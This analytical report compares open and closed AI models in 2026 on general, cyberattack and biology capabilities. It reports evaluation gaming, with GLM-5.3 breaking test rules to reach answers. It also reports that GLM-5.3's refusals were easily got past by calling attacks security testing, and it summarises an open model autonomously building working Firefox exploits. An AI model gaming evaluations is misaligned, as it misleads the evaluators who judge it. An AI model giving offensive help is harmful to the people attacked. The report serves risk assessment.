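Meta has changed direction most visibly. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published the essay *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, and less than two years later the company launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. It then resumed open releases in stages. On 10 August 2026 it openly released Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE (2026), *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*). When it launched Muse Spark 1.3 in early September, it would not say whether it would release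 the weights (Constantin (2026), *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October it opened Muse Spark 1.2 after giving it extra safety training, but kept the newer Muse Wonder closed.

OpenAI moved towards the same arrangement in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first language model with published weights since GPT-2 in 2019. In July 2026 Krywko described both OpenAI and Google as offering families of open models while reserving their most capable systems for their own services.

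Alibaba has been inconsistent about releasing its best models openly. From mid-2024 it published most of its Qwen models but generally kept the best ones closed. On 3 August 2026 it launched Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model at the time, and promised to release the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Days later, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported that large commercial users would have to pay a share of their revenue. On 16 November Alibaba released a new flagship, Qwen4-Max, and kept its weights closed.

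The price of Qwen4-Max fits the model with a rival fairly well. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) gives the price as $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, less than the $2 and $6 that Alibaba had charged overseas customers for Qwen3.8-Max. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5, while Moonshot's open Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Alibaba could keep its flagship closed, but it couldn't charge much for it when a free model was better at some tasks. Closing Qwen4-Max also did little to hinder attackers, since they could still download Kimi.

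Baidu used to be the firmest opponent of openness among the large Chinese firms. Its chief executive, Robin Li, repeatedly called open-source AI a "wealth trap" (*In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model*, 2026). After DeepSeek's success, Baidu opened ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025, and in November 2026 it published two versions of ERNIE 5.5 Flash. The first is the model as it stood at the end of pretraining (Baidu, *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base*, 2026). It never had refusal training, so anyone misusing it has none to undo. The second, released on 24 November, has a permissive, royalty-free licence (ifanr, *百度正式开源文心 5.5 Flash Preview*, 2026). Baidu designed Flash to be cheap to train and run, so its release doesn't settle whether the company would open its strongest model.

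Mistral still releases its flagship model openly. It offered a preview of Mistral Large 4 through an API on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. In the three weeks between, further reinforcement learning raised the model's Terminal-Bench score from 28% to 41%, and Mistral advertised the gains in coding and defensive cybersecurity together. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) ranks the model behind the best Chinese open models, although Mistral calls it the best open model for coding. It also trailed two Chinese models in Amazon's tests, scoring 39.4 on coding tasks that Amazon had kept out of its own training data, against 44.3 for GLM-5.3 and 58.6 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

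Amazon ran those tests for the launch of Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house, on 1 December 2026. Ergo scored 65.4, the highest of any open model in the comparison, although the tasks came from Amazon's own businesses and may suit its model (Amazon, 2026). The company makes chips and rents out computing, so it can profit from a model it gives away. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) describes a standard hosted version that writes more than 400 tokens a second and a limited preview, on Amazon's newest chips, that writes 2,200. Because Amazon is selling speed, the free copy can have all the capabilities of the paid version.

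### Whether developers with less computing can keep following

Many firms that release strong models openly have far less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Computing power limits how large a model a firm can train and how many experiments it can run, so a gap this large could leave open models further and further behind.

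It doesn't, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that capability depends only on the computing a developer uses, and that every developer's computing grows by a factor *g* each year. A developer with *R* times less than the leader will reach the leader's present level after

*L* = log *R* / log *g* years.

If computing grows fourfold a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing lags by about 20 months for as long as the gap stays tenfold. If that developer uses its computing five times as efficiently as the leader, the effective gap is only twofold and the lag is six months. Six months is within the four-to-seven-month range AISI measured for cyber skills, so trailing firms may be offsetting much of their disadvantage through efficiency.

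Epoch AI doubts that these rivals keep up with the leading firms by inventing better methods. A shortage of computing power can encourage clever shortcuts, and DeepSeek has found several, but testing new methods also takes a lot of computing power. Some methods also save more on larger training runs, which favours the firms that can afford them. The leading firms also pay better, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most of the biggest advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

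Copying a capability is easier than inventing it. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was a breakthrough, but a small academic team came fairly close to matching it within seven months, with little public information to work from. Several developers built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs, and people who know that something works can see where to spend their effort.

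But leaders can copy too, most easily from firms that publish their work. A follower that learned a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Copying doesn't spare firms the cost of research either, since MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI thinks distillation helps more, perhaps narrowing the gap severalfold, but doubts that all these advantages together make up for a tenfold shortage.

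The main argument that the lag will grow is about computing power. American firms are building enormous data centres, while export controls and weaker domestic chips hold Chinese developers back. In the calculation above, raising the effective gap from two to four would double the lag to a year. Leading firms can also use their best models in their own research, and Interconnects predicts that they will gain from seeing how people use their products at work. Tang Jie, who heads Z.ai, has said that the distance between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

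Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report the opposite pattern. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each opened by a closed model with a new kind of ability, and measure how long open models took to match that model on tests typical of the era. In the reasoning era, which began with o1 in September 2024, this took 8.5 months. In the present era of agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, an open model matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. They find that the time has roughly halved with each era, because other firms keep working out what the leader did.

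Three eras are not many to draw a trend from, and the result depends on which model and which tests represent each one. The method also measures how long it takes to match the first model of an era, and by then the leading models have improved. Cloutier and colleagues prefer the closed Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests. Amazon's results can support both sides. On its very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5, well above the 7.3 of OpenAI's older closed model, GPT-5.5, but far below the 72.6 of the newer closed model, Claude Fable 5.2.

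Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. After that, the gap depends on how many chips China can make, rent or smuggle. That forecast seems reasonable, but it covers only developers that are short of computing power, and Meta and Amazon are among the world's largest buyers of AI chips. Lambert placed Meta's Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on standard benchmarks, and about level with the best models from OpenAI and Google. If Meta had published those weights in October 2026, open models would immediately have almost matched the best closed models on those tests, without any progress in China.

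## How far open models trail closed ones

There are two ways to measure how far open models trail closed ones. The gap is how many more points the best closed model scores than the best open one on a given day. The lag is how much time has passed since a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. On a graph of scores over time, the gap is the vertical distance between the closed and open lines, and the lag is the horizontal distance.

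If closed models improve at a steady pace, either number gives the other:

lag = gap / pace.

When closed models gain 14 points a year, a 7-point gap is a six-month lag. If they gained 28 points a year and the gap stayed at 7, the lag would fall to three months, even though open models were no closer in ability. A falling lag can therefore mean either that open models are catching up or that closed ones are improving faster.

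### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single test can track the gap between open and closed models for long, because the best models soon answer nearly every question. In October 2025 Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one number based on its scores on at least four benchmarks from a pool of more than three dozen. The index came out of work with researchers at Google DeepMind. It puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year.

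ECI scores are estimates that change as new test results come in. Between the October 2025 and May 2026 data, the score of Moonshot's open model Kimi K2 rose from 134.8 to 140.6, while that of OpenAI's closed o3 rose from 144.2 to 147.3. The gap between them shrank from 9.4 points to 6.7, although neither model had changed.

### An eight-point gap and a four-month lag

Epoch AI compared the best open and closed models on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At a rate of progress of 14 points a year, that gap would imply a lag of about seven months, but Epoch AI calculated a lag of four months from release dates.

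Most of the difference comes from what counts as catching up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated all the scores many times from random samples of the test results. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, even if the closed model scored higher in the other 95%. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months.

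That leaves about one month, which is within the margin of error. The 90% confidence interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or six to just over nine months at the long-run pace. That pace is also an average over two years, and closed models don't improve evenly.

The estimated lag of Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 depends on how it is measured. When the model came out on 16 June 2026, its ECI score was 152.0, which was 10.5 points below the 162.5 of the best closed model, Claude Fable 5. At the long-run pace, that gap is nine months. But the first closed model to score at least 152.0 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, which makes the lag seven months. The second estimate is shorter because closed models improved faster than usual after Gemini 3 Pro, gaining more than nine points in seven months.

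Under the lenient rule, the lag could be even shorter, because the error range of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155.1, overlaps with that of GLM-5.2. If the two were treated as equal, the matching date would be 4 February 2026, the day before a better closed model appeared, and the lag would be just over four months. So GLM-5.2 was four, seven or nine months behind on a single index, depending on what counts as a match. The lenient rule is better for estimating the earliest date by which an open model might have had some ability, and the strict rule for estimating the most likely date.

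In October 2025, Epoch AI made a similar estimate for the period since January 2023. It found an average lag of 3.5 months (confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) and an average gap of 7 points (0 to 14). The lag varied widely over that period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. The lag in May 2026 was slightly longer than the earlier average, but the method had changed and the difference is small compared with the uncertainty, so the difference is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind.

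### Public and private tests

Most of the benchmarks behind these figures are public. Some of their questions may end up in a model's training text by accident, and a developer can keep adjusting a model until its scores on well-known tests go up. Either way, the scores rise by more than the model's ability to do unfamiliar work. This makes open models look closer to closed ones than they are only if their scores are inflated more. Epoch AI thinks they probably are, since open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests.

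Analysts who compared nine public and eight private benchmarks in 2026 found that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. They divided each benchmark into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model an open model reached each step. This gave about 110 measurements. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and had grown since.

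The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, found a similar pattern within a single model, GLM-5.2. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI wrote a private test called PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on it than Opus 4.6, which is older than both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The table gives some of CAISI's results in per cent.

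| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench: coding, private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: coding, public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| ExploitBench: writing exploits, public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive: security puzzles, public | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| GPQA Diamond: science questions, public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
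| SMT 2025: school mathematics, public | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public coding test and by 36 on the private one, PortBench. Prior exposure to the public questions may explain part of the difference between these gaps, but PortBench is also a different and harder task, and differences between models show up more on harder tasks.

The longer lag on private tests may also be partly measurement error. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, after checking that it could reproduce Z.ai's published results on two tests. Closed developers have sometimes had an advantage on private tests too. For example, OpenAI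 had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the eight in the comparison. The estimate of eight to ten months may therefore be too high, but these problems are unlikely to explain the whole difference, and four months is probably too low for work unlike the well-known tests. In September 2026, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind on its own test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

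### The lag in December 2026

The most recent general estimate of the lag is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each open model's release and the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. By this measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 on 1 December.

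The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out, because the best open model's score stays the same while the date a closed model first reached that score gets further away. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and Raschka put it 93 days behind. A lag measured on release day is therefore shorter than the average lag over the following months. Epoch AI's day-by-day method measures something closer to that average.

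The measured lag also depends on the index. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index, but on the ECI a closed model had reached K3's score on 5 March 2026, nearly five months before K3's weights were due. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* in October that the new Kimi scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, with 58, and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, with 53 each. Results like this encourage people to expect that the lag will soon vanish. In *Prediction*, Dborin forecast that a frontier open model would appear on 3 December 2026, the day on which Raschka found the best open model three months behind.

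A three-month lag also represents a larger gap in ability than it used to. Between June and November 2026, the highest ECI score rose from 162.5 to 174, about twice the long-run pace. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported the new high, set by Claude Fable 5.2, as a record above the earlier trend. At that pace, three months equals about seven points, close to the gap Epoch AI measured in October 2025 and May 2026. This conversion is rough because it applies the pace of one index to a lag from another, but it suggests that open models had not come much closer in ability and that the lag had shortened mainly because closed models were improving faster.

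### Cyber skills

General indexes mix cyberattack tasks with essay questions and school mathematics, so AISI and CAISI measured cyberattack ability separately. AISI used 70 short tasks on skills such as finding software flaws and working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest 8 require ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every difficulty level as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the leading closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

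AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack by themselves on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the cyber frontier.

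AISI's range of four to seven months combines these two kinds of test. AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives less weight to the longer lag on the simulated networks because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. The step count also doesn't show whether a model stalled because it couldn't carry out the next step of the attack or because it couldn't keep any long task on course.

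CAISI used a different method and got the same result as AISI did on its short tasks. It combined several cyber benchmarks with item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. On the resulting scale, a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber skills, which put it four months behind closed models, but its general ability only matched that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

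But even a short lag can leave a large gap in ability when closed models have just improved sharply. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2 appeared two months later. It was only four months behind by date, but it scored 21.4% on ExploitBench against 57.2% for Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its estimated lag of four to seven months does not predict how soon open models will repeat those jumps.

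The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. So Kimi K3 could break into a small, badly defended network by itself if someone gave it a way in, but not reliably.

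Kimi K3's results were more uneven on ExploitBench, which covers 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and gives credit for each stage of an exploit that a model completes. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 didn't complete the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, for any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models did so for an average of 20. UK AISI / CAISI did not estimate a time lag from these results, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability has a wide margin of error because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

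In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 could write complete exploits by itself, five months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open model earlier that month.

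Epoch AI estimated in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models on cyber skills. The estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which used a cyber version of the ECI. This gap is slightly longer than Anthropic's five months, and counting back by either figure gives a date in spring 2026. The difference between AISI's four to seven months and Epoch AI's six to seven doesn't show that the gap widened, because the two organisations used different tests and models.

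### Sources of bias

Several features of these tests make open models look further behind than they are. AISI did nothing special to draw out the open models' abilities and thinks its results slightly understate what they can do. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusal training in place, though this probably lowered its scores only a little, since the model never refused in a separate trial on ten ExploitBench tasks. The tests also leave out any abilities that users might add by training the weights further.

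When testing the closed models, CAISI switched off their system-level safeguards, the filters and monitoring that surround the public versions. This is the right way to measure how far open developers are behind in ability, but an attacker with an ordinary account has to deal with those safeguards. For that attacker, the closed model's advantage over an open one is smaller than the measured gap, and for a task that the safeguards reliably block, the open model may be more useful.

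Token limits also affect the comparison between open and closed models. On The Last Ones, each run could use up to 100 million tokens, regardless of price. AISI estimates that, at the developers' prices, a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repetition doesn't help with a step that a model can never complete, but it would help a model like Kimi K3, which succeeded once in ten runs. The limit seems to have mattered less on the short tasks, because GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed models when AISI raised it from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million.

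Saturated benchmarks, on which the best models score close to the maximum, understate the gap. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 beat Mythos Preview on school mathematics and came within two points of it on science questions, but scored only about half as high on PortBench. The first two tests alone would suggest that the open model had caught up. The same thing happened with an earlier generation. On tests typical of the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, Cloutier and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o by December 2024, with 94.1 points to 95.5, but reasoning models had already appeared by then.

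Scores can also be too high because a model breaks the rules of a test. The security firm Irregular evaluated GLM-5.3 in October 2026. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the model violated instructions in some evaluations, though it also succeeded at multi-stage attacks in others. Closed models sometimes break the rules too, so this distorts the measured lag only if evaluators catch it more often in one group than in the other.

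The largest unknown is what closed developers have but don't sell. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and Epoch AI leaves out any model without enough public test results. Both acknowledge that developers may have reached a given level earlier in private. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so measuring the lag from the first public model of the same strength misses the time before that model's release. Government evaluators can correct for this when a developer gives them access, as CAISI's results for Mythos Preview show, but they can't count the months the company had a model before anyone else tested it.

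### General ability, cyberattack, biology and chemistry

In public tests in 2026, open models trailed closed ones by roughly three to six months in general ability, though a lag of seven months or more is more likely for unfamiliar work. The evidence for cyber skills is better because AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI used different methods and all estimated a lag of four to seven months. That range applies only to the best open model at the time of each test, and not to every cyber skill. Kimi K3, for example, failed to complete a single exploit.

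There is far less evidence about biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a finding by the non-profit SaferAI that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on both biological and cyber tasks. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. The near-equal scores on science questions in CAISI's table suggest that open models have nearly caught up in textbook knowledge. But those questions are multiple-choice, so they are weak evidence of whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. None of these evaluators gives a separate lag for chemistry. Applying the cyber figure to it would be a guess, and AISI itself says its results can't support doing so.

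## What test scores say about real harm

An attacker needs much more than a model that does well on tests. The real task has to resemble the one in the test, and the person has to be able to use the model's help. That person also needs equipment, materials or access to a target, and the attempt has to get past any defences. Let *t*, *u*, *e* and *d* be the chances of getting through these four steps, each assuming that the earlier ones went well. The chance that an attempt does harm is then

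*t* × *u* × *e* × *d*.

If the four chances are 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, about one attempt in 110 succeeds. A model that always gave correct instructions would raise *t* to 1 but increase the overall chance by only a ninth, while a model that helped twice as many people carry out the instructions would double it. Test scores are mainly evidence about *t*, so they matter most where a lack of knowledge was holding attackers back.

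A high test score is stronger evidence of danger in cyberattack than in biology. A model can do much of the work a person would otherwise do in a cyberattack, because it can run programs and correct its own mistakes, while in biology someone still has to do the laboratory work.

### Working exploits for Firefox

Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before the corrected browser reaches users. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can use the fix to work out the flaw in the version people still have. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether the open model GLM-5.3 could do this by itself.

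The researchers tested GLM-5.3 on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. For each version, the model had the browser, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day of release. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, they told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped and then gave it no more help. The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. An attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords, or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

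GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions, at about $1,000 each. It had up to 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

This was harder than ExploitBench, where evaluators give the model a known flaw, its fix and one component of Chrome. Mozilla describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements, so GLM-5.3 had to work out which changes fixed security flaws. It then had to get past the protections of a complete browser. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic found that Firefox's other layers of defence would have stopped the exploits its model had written. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mythos Preview also failed to get round some of these defences.

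GLM-5.3's six out of six is not directly comparable to the result Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. GLM-5.3 could choose among the fixes for each version, while Anthropic counted each fix separately.

The six successes were also not fully independent, because GLM-5.3 needed another flaw that nobody had published to attack the most recent versions, and it found the same one by itself in every attempt. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. It is unknown whether a similar attack would work on that version, but the researchers expect it to be much harder. They also spent about $100,000 trying to attack Chrome in the same way and failed. They don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed.

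The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early tests and building a realistic offline copy of the setting. Spread over six versions, that is about $17,000 each. An attacker wouldn't have to repeat all the research, but would have to build a similar setup. The researchers meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but they are specialists, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

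Simulated networks test a different part of an attack, which is whether a model can keep a long operation going. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. But the people who build a simulated network choose its flaws and decide how well to defend it, so a model may succeed because they made the network too easy to attack.

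GLM-5.3 faced the same protections that Firefox's roughly 200 million users were relying on at the time. The study is therefore much better evidence about *d* than a simulated network is, at least for one browser. It doesn't cover the rest of an attack, such as luring someone to the page, turning a stolen password into control of a company's network, or avoiding a security team that is watching for attackers.

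### Whether the model will help

Two models with the same score may not be equally dangerous if one refuses to help. No company hosting GLM-5.3, including its developer Z.ai, blocked any of the work on Firefox, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise. According to The Next Web, the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

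CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 hacking requests. It probably refused because those requests stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 seems to respond more to how a request is worded than to what the work could do, so an attacker who calls the job security testing will usually get help. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but Epoch AI's experience with GLM-5.3 is consistent with the GLM-5.3 result.

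Defenders can use open models too, which may make attacks less likely to succeed. In 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. The Firefox study's researchers make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

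### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

AI models have done very well on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Novices also do better on such tests when they can consult a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of questions. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores available.

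*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help as much in a real laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. This trial, run by the research organisation Active Site, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers.

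Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a fully equipped laboratory with nobody to teach them. They worked on five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence modelling how a virus is made. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
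| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Completed the cell culture task, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

The 95% confidence interval for the first ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

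The researchers got a more sensitive estimate by pooling all five tasks, although they chose this analysis after seeing the data. Models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and the estimated chance that they helped at all was about 86%. Participants with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The models of 2025 most likely helped a little, but the trial provides no evidence that they turned beginners into capable virologists, even though participants could use o3.

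### Two readings of the trial

Many biologists have long argued that written knowledge was never the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. On this view, beginners fail because they lack manual skill and the judgement to tell when something has gone wrong, which neither a textbook nor a chatbot can teach. Two findings fit this view. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, as you would expect if people learn laboratory work by watching it. Participants who used the models more heavily also did no better at cell culture than those who used them less.

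Other findings don't fit this view well. Experts had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group without models succeeded at it. Some failures on other tasks came from a lack of correct information. On a core task that required analysing genetic sequences, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. A more accurate model would remove that obstacle even if participants' practical skills didn't improve.

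People who think the trial understates the present danger point out that its models are old. On Epoch AI's general index, the open GLM-5.2 scored above both o3 and GPT-5, which participants received partway through the trial. An open model from mid-2026 is probably at least as helpful as the closed models in the trial, although general ability isn't the same as skill in biology. The participants also weren't the most effective users. They had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those given models never uploaded an image for one to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

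The trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the process into separate tasks. This affects *e* and *u* in the opposite direction from the models' age. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by one of the people who ran the trial, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

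A future trial could test which view is right by adding a third group that gets complete, correct instructions written by experts for the same harmless tasks, but no help from a model. Better models could be expected to help beginners a good deal if this group finished much more often than people with only the internet. If it finished hardly more often, a lack of written knowledge would not be the obstacle, and even perfect instructions would add little.

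Repeating the original comparison with current models would also help. If many more people finished with models than before, while the internet group did no better than before, the age of the models would explain much of the earlier result. The new trial would have to be larger, because if 6.6% of people finish without a model, it would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. GovAI recommends running trials every six months, and says finding skilled people to organise them is harder than funding them.

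Trials with trained biologists are also missing, and they may matter more. Biologists already have much of the practical skill that beginners lack, so correct written advice could help them more. GovAI wants researchers to start testing designs for such trials now.

### Thresholds that open models have passed

The open model GLM-5.3 has passed a hazard threshold for cyberattacks, because it already gives attackers real help. It turned public information into working attacks on a browser then in use, even though Barry puts it six to seven months behind closed models. It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 reaches the levels in OpenAI's framework, which require more than working exploits.

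| OpenAI's level | Evidence about open models | Has an open model passed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, High | GLM-5.3 removes one bottleneck, the writing of exploits, but completed only 3 of 13 simulated operations | Partly shown |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | GLM-5.3 found an unknown flaw in Firefox but had no comparable success against Chrome | Not shown |
| Biology and chemistry, High | Open models score well on written tests, but the laboratory trial used closed models | Unknown |
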